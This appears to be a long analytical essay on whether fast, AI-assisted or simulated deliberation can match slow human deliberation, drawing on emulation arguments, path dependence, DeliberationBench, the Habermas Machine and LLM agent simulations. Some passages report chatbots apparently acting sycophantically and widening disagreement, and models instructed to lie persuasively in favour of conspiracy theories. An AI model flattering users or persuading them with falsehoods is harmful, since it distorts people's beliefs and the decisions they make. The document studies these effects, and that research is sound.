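3. Therefore the fast version reaches the same conclusion.

In symbols, if s_n is everything in the participants' minds after n steps, and u_n is the new information or experience they get at that point, then

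$$s_{n+1} = f(s_n, u_n)$$

where f describes how people change. Nothing in the equation refers to hours or days, so the clock speed can't alter the result. DeGroot's model of discussion, in which Nadia and Owen averaged their ratings, is a special case without new inputs. If chance plays a part, the fast and slow versions have the same probability of reaching each conclusion, though any two runs may differ.

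The argument is valid, and it applies even to sleep. If a computer ran an emulation of Nadia at 1,000 times normal speed, she could live through the city's three months of deliberation, nights included, in just over two hours. Her memories would settle and fade as usual, since the emulation would include whatever the brain does during sleep. So the evidence that breaks and sleep sometimes matter is a reason to include them, but it doesn't show that a night's sleep must take eight real hours.

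Hardly any proposal satisfies the second premise. Nobody can yet run a human mind on a computer, so the proposals people could try soonest all change the steps. Even a perfect emulation would need the same inputs.

### Inputs that keep their own pace

Some of what people learn during a deliberation comes from things that happen in the world. If a share p of the elapsed time is thinking, which a computer can make k times faster, and the rest is waiting for events, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

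$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/k}$$

Suppose emulations could speed up 60 of the city's 90 days, and residents spend the other 30 waiting for a traffic trial. With p = 2/3 and k = 1,000, the process becomes only three times faster. Making the emulations a million times faster would save just another hour and a half.

An emulated resident running at 1,000 times normal speed would also experience the 30-day wait as 82 years. If she spent that time thinking about the charge, she would go through steps that the ordinary resident never took, and people who think about the same question for longer often just become more extreme. The organisers could pause her until the results came in, which would keep the steps the same but not shorten the wait.

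They could instead simulate the trial, but a simulation contains only what its designers put into it or what follows from that. If the designers assumed that people never get used to paying, the simulated residents would never get used to it and would vote accordingly. Simulating other people's replies has the same problem. If the AI wrongly predicts what Owen will say to Nadia, she answers an argument he would not have made, and the error can affect everything she says next.

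The emulated person's strange situation creates a further difficulty for Christiano's proposal. Christiano points out that they would realise early on that they are hypothetical, which might change how much they think hypothetical people matter. Readers who replied to *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* raised other possibilities. Someone shut away for decades with one moral question might grow resentful or mentally ill. Any entertainment they made for themselves could change their values or distract them for good. They would have to build their whole environment from nothing, so small early choices might have large effects on their conclusions. If they were partly selfish, they might tell the AI to look after the emulated people instead of the real ones.

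### Splitting long thought into short pieces

*Factored cognition* changes the steps on purpose. It breaks a long piece of thinking into many short tasks, which different people or AI systems do with very little context. One person's 100 hours of thought would become 600 ten-minute tasks. If the tasks were all independent, 600 workers could finish in ten minutes. If they formed 12 layers, each depending on the results of the one before, the job would take two hours.

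Ought, an American research non-profit, tested this with people in the late 2010s. In one design, programmers worked on mathematical problems in relay. Each worked for ten minutes, then left notes for the next person, who had to rely on them. Teams solved some of the problems, but every newcomer had to use part of the ten minutes to learn what the others had done.

A later experiment, which Ought described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), came closer to deliberation. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some of the false claims by noticing implausible steps in the arguments for them. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method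 was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

Such disagreement matters more as arguments get longer. If each participant judges a step correctly 90% of the time, a sound argument with five steps has a 59% chance of being accepted (0.9⁵), and one with 20 steps has a 12% chance. Asking three people about each step and taking the majority view raises the accuracy per step to 97.2%, and the 20-step argument's chance to 57%. This takes three times as much labour but no more elapsed time.

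Majority voting can't correct a mistake that no participant can see from the single step they were given. One participant might confirm that a congestion charge would pay for more buses, and another that a night-shift nurse could take a bus instead of driving. Both could be right as far as they know, but neither would notice that the extra buses stop at midnight. To catch the mistake, someone has to consider the bus schedule and the nurse's hours together.

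Splitting the work also prevents people's priorities from changing as they think, and that change may be the main point of reflection. A person who thinks about fairness for 100 hours may come to care about different things and ask different questions by the end, while 600 people who think for ten minutes each keep the priorities they started with. Ought's participants didn't need to develop new priorities, because anyone could check the claims against the reviews.

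### When reflection has more than one endpoint

Even a perfect copy of slow deliberation is only as good a guide as the original, and the original might have reached a different conclusion. *Path dependence* means that the conclusion depends on how the deliberation unfolds, including accidents such as which argument someone hears first.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Two residents start at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and read the same two essays on the congestion charge. Essay A argues for a 9 and essay B for a 1. Each resident moves halfway towards an essay if its position is within four points of their own, and otherwise dismisses it.

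| Order | Start | After one essay | After both | After many re-readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5 | 7 | 7 | close to 9 |
| B, then A | 5 | 3 | 3 | close to 1 |

Both residents have the same information, and more time only makes them disagree more. An AI that ran the process a thousand times faster would reproduce either result, but that would not help the city decide which order to use.

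In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenges the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, given full information and unlimited time to think. Such a person might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines meeting one, "galaxy Joe", who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that the real Joe can't understand, and who insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The real Joe may be unable to tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something important or has just become alien to him.

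More information won't necessarily settle it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no factual errors, turns most of its readers into egoists. Reading it looks like brainwashing to the altruist now, but would feel like an insight afterwards. Somebody still has to decide whether an ideal reflection includes the novel.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure, and finds problems with each. A neutral standard, such as full information, doesn't tell people how to resolve conflicts between their values. They could use the procedure they favour now, but they may be torn between several, or favour a bad one. Or they could use the procedure their ideal selves would favour, but they would first need a procedure to identify those selves. Almost any process, including brainwashing, can pass the test of whether people who go through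 it approve of it afterwards.

If Carlsmith is right, slow deliberation has no single result for a fast process to preserve. If the city held 100 separate slow assemblies, 60 might approve the charge and 40 might reject it. A fast assembly that rejected it would therefore have done nothing wrong. At best, a fast assembly would have the same 60% chance of approving the charge.

If 60% of slow assemblies approve a proposal and 40% reject it, two picked at random would agree only about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An AI that always predicted approval would agree with a slow assembly 60% of the time, more often than another slow assembly would, but its predictions would give no sign that the question was nearly open. A fair comparison of fast and slow deliberation therefore needs several slow runs, to show how much they vary.

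Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem, noting that different starting definitions of what people want might lead to different stable endpoints or to much the same one. In his later post *What I Think, If Not Why*, the aim is to find whatever has the most coherent support across the possible results of reflection for the whole species. Carlsmith also thinks the endpoints may have a good deal in common. Few of his possible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for the actual Carlsmith to do so. A fast process may therefore be more trustworthy for ruling options out than for choosing one, which fits Yudkowsky's advice to listen more readily to warnings than to instructions.

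Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing them, and can treat their idealised selves as advisers at most. On this view, an AI that calculates what someone would choose does not save them any work, because they still have to choose.

### Whether good reasoning should converge

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can reply that ethics may be like mathematics, where two people can take different routes to a theorem, at different speeds, and still arrive at the same result. If so, careful reasoners should approach the same answers, and it shouldn't matter much which argument they heard first. This would support far more than the invariance argument does, because an AI could reason in a completely different way from humans and still reach the conclusion that the long reflection would have reached.

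Bentham's Bulldog relies partly on this possibility. They think superintelligent AIs with an aptitude for philosophy would probably find moral truths, if there are any. They guess that a world built on a reasonable compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world without any such guidance would have less than 10% of that.

Realism doesn't guarantee convergence in practice, however. Even if a moral truth exists, reasoners could settle on different errors, as the two residents in the model might if the correct rating were 5. Agreement doesn't prove success either. Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before governments hand over power, mainly to stop any one company from imposing its own values. But if those AIs learned from much the same text, they could share the same mistakes. Bentham's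 Bulldog accepts that ethics doesn't seem checkable line by line, as a mathematical proof is, but expects AIs to overcome this difficulty.

If there are no moral truths to find, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AIs act for a kind of parliament, with seats divided according to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In their example, 50% of the seats go to totalists, who want the most total well-being. People with person-affecting views, who tend to see no moral reason to create extra happy people, get 30%. The other 20% go to those who think an extra life is good only if its quality is above a certain level.

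But the AIs would first have to work out those percentages, and the results could depend on the path their reflection took. If another equally reasonable path gave the totalists 30% of the seats, the same AIs would use the resources of space quite differently.

### Whether the slow result deserves to be the standard

So far, a fast process has counted as a success if it matches the slow one. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this sets the standard too low. They quote Evan Williams, who doubts that any past society avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and torture. Those societies had centuries to think, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no serious moral errors. They suggest that one of our errors is ignoring the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered. Even if an AI convinced people that this suffering mattered,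 they might do nothing, just as many who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it.

The experiments on human deliberation give this some support. Question order swayed even trained philosophers, and the Geneva students who were not asked for their positions mostly followed their groups. A fast process that disagreed with such conclusions might be correcting them.

An AI that disagrees with humans might be reasoning better or making new mistakes, and the disagreement alone can't show which. The comparison with Magnus Carlsen works because chess has winners, so a beginner can see who is better without understanding the moves. For moral questions, Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking professional philosophers whether the AIs outperform the best humans. That may be a sensible check, but the philosophers' judgment is a product of slow human reflection, which is the standard the AIs were supposed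 to surpass. Success in running a company would show that an AI is competent, and perhaps honest, but would be very little evidence that it is right about wild animals.

The argument from speed has a similar gap. If decisions are coming too fast, people can use faster decision-makers, but they can also try to slow the decisions down. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, lists slowing the intelligence explosion and making explicitly temporary commitments as ways to keep options open. A temporary commitment would let a government act on a fast answer now and have a slower process confirm or overturn it later. Bentham's Bulldog similarly concedes that an early hand-off should ideally be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention.

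People can also judge a fast conclusion for themselves. Yudkowsky thinks someone acting on another person's behalf should not go beyond what that person would readily accept. If Fred still disagrees after hearing the argument, his disagreement decides the matter. If an AI predicted what the city's residents would decide after four weekends, the city could apply the same rule by showing them the prediction and the reasons for it, then asking whether they agreed. But the AI would have to present the reasons without steering the residents, since a persuasive enough system could win their approval for either answer.

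## Short conversations with AI compared with days of deliberation

Researchers can already test AI advice because the people who receive it still make their own decisions. They can have people discuss a question with a chatbot for a few minutes, then check whether their opinions match those reached after days of deliberation. The most direct comparison is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which uses four deliberative polls as its standard.

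### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine came from three America in One Room polls and covered taxes, benefits, climate and voting. The other 36 came from Meta's Community Forum and covered how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, while a control group chatted with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

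The instructions encouraged people to explore their own views and treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, and the models were not told to persuade them. Conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of people said theirs had changed their views. Counting increases and decreases alike, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, though some of that movement is ordinary inconsistency in how people answer.

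The main test compared each proposal's average shift in support after the AI conversations with its average shift in the original poll, rather than comparing individual people. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), which suggests that it resulted from discussing the topic. But the control group was only a third the size of the group that discussed the topic, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect.

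The choice of model made little difference, although people found GPT-5 less enjoyable and less convincing than most other models. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

### The same direction, but a different verdict

A p-value of 0.02 means that chance alone would rarely produce an association this strong, but the association could still be modest. If the 29 political questions were independent, a correlation of about 0.43 would give that p-value, and the polls' shifts would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the AI shifts (0.43² ≈ 0.18). The true relationship may be stronger, because noise in both sets of averages weakens the measured correlation.

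Even a perfect correlation would not guarantee the same conclusions. The correlation is 1 whenever

$$\text{AI shift} = a + b \times \text{poll shift}$$

with any positive b. In this invented example, a is 0 and b is one third, and the city adopts any proposal with an average rating above 5.

| Proposal | Before | Shift in poll | Shift after AI | Result of poll | Result after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
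| Congestion charge | 4.5 | +0.9 | +0.3 | 5.4, adopt | 4.8, reject |
| More night buses | 6.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 6.8, adopt | 6.4, adopt |
| Car-free Sundays | 5.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 4.7, reject | 5.1, adopt |
| Higher parking fees | 3.8 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 4.1, reject | 3.9, reject |

Every shift is in the right direction, but the city makes the opposite decision on two of the four proposals. In reality, people's starting opinions may also differ, because the AI experiment came years after the polls. Hewitt and colleagues excluded immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

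The two processes also had different effects on disagreement. The standard deviation of opinion rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions after the AI conversations, but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and was effectively unchanged after the AI conversations, widening by 0.03 points.

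These contrasts are less certain than the shifts in the averages. The rise in spread was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), and the researchers had not preregistered the analysis of the partisan gap. The fall in spread in the polls comes from comparing opinions before and after deliberation, and in the 2022 poll on virtual worlds, opinions converged even more among people who had not deliberated.

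### Why opinions may not have converged

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Suppose Nadia rates the congestion charge at 3 and Owen rates it at 7. If the chatbot agrees with each of them, Nadia might move to 2 and Owen to 8. The average would stay at 5, but the gap between them would grow from four points to six.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt did not test this explanation, and they say in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that they are not sure of it. It is plausible, though. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. Participants saw a chatbot as unbiased when it agreed with them and biased when it didn't. A direct test would compare an ordinary model with one instructed to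 argue back.

The instructions could also explain the result without flattery, because they invited people to explore their own views. In Tesser and Conlee's experiments, people who did that alone often became more extreme. But in one experiment that Enríquez and colleagues describe, people took extreme positions less often after talking with a chatbot that only asked them to spell out the arguments for their position and added no information.

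The absence of other people may also matter. One of the four polls in the comparison, the American climate event of September 2021, had an automated moderator, but participants still talked to each other. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes groups of about ten in which speakers queued for 45-second turns. The software prompted quiet members, stepped in when someone was uncivil, and asked the group to vote on whether it had covered a proposal well enough to move on.

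On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, opinions changed significantly more among the 962 participants than among the 661 controls. Republicans who started out most sceptical of climate policies moved the most, which brought the parties closer together. So people can still converge when software runs the discussion. The chatbot users may have needed to hear from people who disagreed with them, to have the balanced briefing and expert panels, or simply to spend more time.

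### Why the comparison cannot isolate time

The first deliberative poll, in Manchester, had a timetable of 675 minutes, nearly 70 times as long as the average AI conversation. The AI conversations also lacked a vetted briefing, experts, fellow citizens and an overnight break. Their participants had signed up to an online research platform, whereas the polls invited representative samples. With so many differences, partial agreement between the results doesn't show that time is unimportant. The shorter time could have shifted opinions in one direction while the absence of fellow citizens shifted them back.

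Comparing total hours also overstates how much speaking time people lose in a short conversation with AI. In the South Korean nuclear poll, each participant had only about 25 minutes to speak over three days. Someone alone with a chatbot doesn't have to wait for a turn, so a ten-minute conversation gives them a good part of that speaking time. Participants spent the rest of the poll reading and listening, and listening seems to change minds even among people who say nothing.

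An inexpensive experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would give everyone the same briefing and the same model, then randomly assign them to one ten-minute conversation, one hour-long conversation, or six ten-minute conversations spread over a week. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of more time on task, and comparing the last two would show the effect of spreading an hour over a week.

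People may also reach the same conclusion for worse reasons. Hewitt and colleagues did not identify which parts of the conversations changed people's minds. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. A resident who supports the congestion charge because a chatbot overstated its effect on asthma would count as a success on this benchmark.

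Kroner Dale and colleagues don't treat a perfect match with the polls as the goal either. They have to assume that another random sample of the public would have changed its mind in much the same way. Each poll ran only once, so nobody can check this assumption.

### How long the changes last

Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions straight after the conversation. The best-known evidence that changes of opinion from talking with AI can last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then presented evidence tailored to that theory, while a control group had an unrelated conversation. According to Neuroscience News, the conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, over three rounds.

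Costello and colleagues report that belief fell by about 20%, so someone who had rated a theory at 80 would typically drop to about 64. In the first of their two experiments, the effect was still there when they surveyed people again after ten days and after two months. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* also reports lasting reductions.

The 2024 paper contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a mistake in merging code added stray rows to the public data. They released corrected data in September 2026 and reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI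 chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

After the online America in One Room poll on electoral reform, by contrast, several of the largest shifts shrank by about half within three months. The subjects differ too much to conclude that the effects of AI conversations last longer than those of deliberation. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims that evidence can contradict, and a person who learns why a claim is false has a specific reason not to return to it. There may be no such fact about whether it is fair to charge a nurse and a banker the same. Still, the conspiracy believers presumably went back to their usual friends and news sources too, so returning to old surroundings doesn't always undo a change of mind.

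The same kind of conversation can also mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They instructed models to argue for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. The models could shift belief substantially in either direction, and people who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

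Accuracy did have some advantages. Arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes, and a later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A city that offered residents ten minutes with a chatbot would need to check the chatbot's instructions as carefully as an assembly checks its briefing. The instructions also affect how much opinions shift. Hewitt and colleagues note that their models shifted opinions only modestly compared with those in a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which told models to persuade people about politics.

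The climate poll with the automated moderator has a longer follow-up, though it measured voting. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that a year later, participants who considered climate change most important were about 10% more likely than similar controls to want a Democratic Congress, while those who considered it unimportant were 23% less likely. Participants' votes apparently followed their views on climate more closely than controls' votes did. But people were asked how important climate change was at the time of the follow-up, so the poll itself may have changed who was in each group, and comparing participants with controls within these groups is not a clean experiment.

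### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

A chatbot that talks to one resident at a time doesn't help residents agree with each other. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to do that. It writes a statement that everyone in a group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure, which takes a group of about five people some 15 minutes per question:

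1. Each person has five minutes to write a private paragraph with their opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, judging from what they wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election and selects the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning statements.
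5. The people rank these statements themselves, and their real votes decide which one goes forward.
6. Each person writes a private critique of it.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, using the same simulated election.
8. The people rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of these and the original winner.

The voting rule in step 4 compares drafts in pairs so that similar drafts don't split the vote. Suppose three of five residents favour the congestion charge, and the model has written two almost identical drafts supporting it and one opposing it. If everyone voted only for their favourite, the supporters might split two to one, and one supporting draft would tie with the opposing draft at two votes each. When the drafts are compared in pairs, each supporting draft beats the opposing one by three votes to two.

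To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, but the mediators were not professionals and this comparison left out the critique stage. In other experiments, people chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time, so the critique stage seems worth the few minutes it takes.

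The procedure also changed opinions on the questions themselves. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so an 80 to 20 split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so an average rise of eight points equals roughly one net switch per five group discussions.

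Another 75 groups read and rated one another's paragraphs without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not change. But these groups did not write critiques either, so the extra thinking involved in writing them may explain part of the difference. Opinions also converged in a similar way on questions where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so people may be responding to a good compromise, regardless of who writes it.

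### A citizens' assembly in three hours

In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues tried the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, which organises lotteries for citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people to match the British population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed three questions each time. The table lists some of the statements and the share of participants who agreed with each.

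| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The second and third statements went from minority to majority support. The evidence was fairly strong for the shifts on prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Opinion on Brexit did not change. These results come from an exploratory analysis without a control group, and nobody held a slower assembly on the same questions for comparison.

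On these five questions, different groups tended to move in the same direction. This is weak evidence against path dependence, since the groups never met and could easily have settled on different answers. But the machine could also have pushed them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards one side moved further towards it, and found no reliable link (p = 0.15). That result makes a large bias from the machine less likely, but the check would probably miss a small one.

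Each session over the three weeks covered three new questions, so no one had a week to think about a question between discussions. The assembly also left out the experts and fact-finding, which coincided with at least three-quarters of the change in opinion in the Scottish juries. The machine doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group wrongly believed that a congestion charge would raise no money, it could produce a well-written compromise based on that mistake.

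### The dispute over AI mediation

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, begin their case with American rules on who receives a donated kidney. The system won wide praise, but developing it took 20 years and many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and other experts. They argue that AI mediation could let far more people take part in such decisions without giving up equal treatment or careful discussion. They also think a simulated election has an advantage over an ordinary chatbot's summary, because the organisers can see how the system counts votes and change the rule, for instance to give minorities more weight. They accept that much more research is needed.

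The machine writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes. If a person took five minutes to write each of two drafts, a 15-minute round would take 25. Saving ten minutes is useful, but writing summaries can have taken up only a small part of 20 years.

Enríquez and colleagues also want AI to support deliberation, but they think it should make information easier to find without interfering with the thinking itself. They call deliberation "inherently slow" and argue that people can't compress the work of understanding others and revising their beliefs without losing what makes it valuable. They cite a paper on the first America in One Room for this claim, but everyone at that event followed the same timetable, so the paper can't show what would be lost on a faster one.

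Their other objections don't depend on speed. They distinguish AI that finds agreement among things people have already said from AI that writes the agreement for them, as the Habermas Machine does. If people accept a compromise without arguing it out themselves, they may learn less about each other and feel less bound by the result. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues admit that their procedure gives people little chance to form such relationships. A defender could point out that participants criticise and vote on every statement, so they have more control over the wording than someone who only receives a summary.

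Enríquez and colleagues also cite evidence that AI summaries underrepresent minority opinions, but the Habermas Machine's statements did not underrepresent them. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The increase came after members had written their critiques, so an organiser who dropped that round to save time would probably cut the step that helps minorities most.

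The three ways of using AI save and drop different things:

| Step in a slow deliberation | Chatbot conversation | Habermas Machine assembly | Poll with automated moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced briefing | Dropped; the model supplies information | Dropped | Kept |
| Questions to experts | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| Hearing from other people | Dropped | Reduced to reading group statements | Kept, by video |
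| Running the discussion | One model per person | Software | Software |
| Writing a joint statement | Not attempted | Seconds instead of minutes | Not attempted |

The automated moderator saves the cost of hiring and training moderators, but participants spend about as long deliberating as they would with a human one. The other two save far more of people's time, mostly by leaving out the briefing, the experts and the conversations with other citizens. They shorten or replace deliberation much more than they speed it up. The city could restore the missing steps by letting residents read the briefing and question the experts first, then using the machine to draft their recommendations. That would again take most of a weekend, but residents could spend more of it arguing about the charge instead of the wording.

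## Simulated deliberators and longer machine reasoning

People who deliberate with chatbots or AI mediators still reach their own conclusions. Simulated deliberation is a discussion among AI agents, each assigned the profile or views of a person, so it takes no time from human participants. If it gave the same results as human deliberation, the city could test its congestion charge on 100 simulated residents before inviting real ones.

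### Rerunning South Korea's nuclear poll

Jang and colleagues tested this on the Shin-Kori poll, in which most participants ended up in favour of finishing the two reactors. They used individual records from the first survey to build 498 agents for each of six language models. Each agent's profile gave a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The researchers selected records that matched the panel on sex, age and initial opinion, but did not give the agents their respondents' opinions on the reactors.

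The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's arguments and answered again. They then debated in 83 groups of six. In each of three rounds, every agent read the discussion so far and added two to four sentences, and after each round it privately chose a side. The table shows what share of the agents that chose a side favoured resuming construction. The last column comes from a control condition in which the agents never saw one another's contributions.

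| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% |

Initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across the models, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5 was statistically indistinguishable from the panel. Reading the arguments slightly raised support among the real participants but lowered it in five of the six models. After the debates, all six models had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real verdict. The closest model, GPT-4.1-mini, was ten percentage points too low. Guessing 50% would have been more accurate, and predicting that nobody would change their mind would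 have missed by only about two points.

Where two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of different parties, clearly differed on nuclear power, the models identified the more favourable group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. But their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

All six models also correctly stated the real poll's outcome when the researchers asked them directly. To check whether this affected the simulation, Jang and colleagues repeated it with a fictional plant. No model's result moved more than two points closer to the panel's. For GPT-6-luna, final support for resuming construction fell from 45% to 19%, although the arguments were almost word for word the same, so changing the names in a simulation could change its verdict.

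### Agents that never heard each other

In the control condition, which Jang and colleagues call a sealed monologue, each agent spoke three times but could see only its own earlier turns. If the agents in the debates had been persuading one another, the monologues should have produced different final results. For four of the six models, the final results of the debates and monologues were within three points of each other, and the largest gap for any model was nine points.

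The researchers found much the same in debates on other Korean policy questions, with agents built from fictional profiles. Between 41% and 50% of agents changed sides in the debates, and between 39% and 44% did so in the monologues. Hearing others had a small effect, less than one agent per group of six beyond random variation.

The agents' starting opinions often made little difference either. Six GPT-6-luna agents all began by preferring better school curriculums to more support for childcare, and all six ended up preferring childcare. In DeGroot's averaging model, by contrast, a group that begins in full agreement stays there. With GPT-6-sol, on six of seven questions, groups ended with similar views whether they began unanimous on either side or evenly split. An organiser who saw only the last round might mistake this for a consensus reached through argument.

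A one-line reminder of which side an agent had chosen could stop nearly all of this movement. When Jang and colleagues added it to the instructions for GPT-6-sol agents, the share that switched fell from 48% to zero. In the Geneva experiment, students who stated a position at the start also changed their minds less, but they still changed them.

In another test, the researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position on the reactors and varied only the argument's stated source. GPT-6-sol agents switched sides 93% of the time when the argument was labelled as their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In every model, agents switched less often for another participant's argument than for an unlabelled one. This helps explain why the debates and monologues ended alike. Nobody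 ran the same test on people, who may also discount what strangers say.

None of this is obvious from the transcripts. Two AI judges rated the debates on how well speakers justified their views, how respectful they were and how far they considered the common good. The monologues scored at least as high as the debates. Debates in which no agent changed its mind also scored at least as high, except on considering the common good.

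The agents had much less information than the real participants, who had a sourcebook, lectures and three days with experts. Each agent had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. This might explain why the agents responded differently to the debate, but it can't explain the errors at the start, before they had read anything. Five personal details may be too few to predict someone's opinion, although a good pollster with the same details for 498 people would probably have come closer than 29% or 89%.

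Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to find arguments rather than to predict verdicts. Their agents roughly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over three rounds, and most gave reasons for both sides. That could help the city draft a briefing, but the researchers had no data on whether real citizens would raise the same points.

### How much simulated groups disagree

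The DelibSim benchmark tests simulated groups on questions that real citizens' assemblies have considered. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, used it to run 1,980 sessions with groups of five agents on 12 such topics. In every session, the agents filled in a survey twice. In two-thirds of the sessions, they discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys, while the remaining third had no discussion and served as a control. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) gives a fuller account of the results.

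The discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of quality, practically the same as the 2.98 for a human deliberative poll. But the agents improved less on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well a group's conclusions fit its reasons. With detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their score rose by 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The gain was largest on the practical question of the Fremantle bridge. The score fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala.

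To measure diversity, the study treated each participant's survey answers as a point x in space and took the average distance between pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

On a single question, three residents who rate the congestion charge at 1, 5 and 9 are 5.3 points apart on average, while three agents who rate it at 5, 5 and 6 are 0.7 points apart. On the full surveys, the average distance between members of the human groups fell from 18.8 to 17.6 after deliberation. In the AI groups, it rose from about 6.5 to between 6.8 and 6.9. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance to only about 9.5.

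Some of this uniformity comes from the design. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model, with identical instructions and the randomness in its answers set to zero. Near-copies can hardly become more alike, and they are likely to drift apart a little once each has said something different. The low initial dispersion therefore supports the claim that perspectives are missing more strongly than the later rise supports the claim that models deliberate differently from humans.

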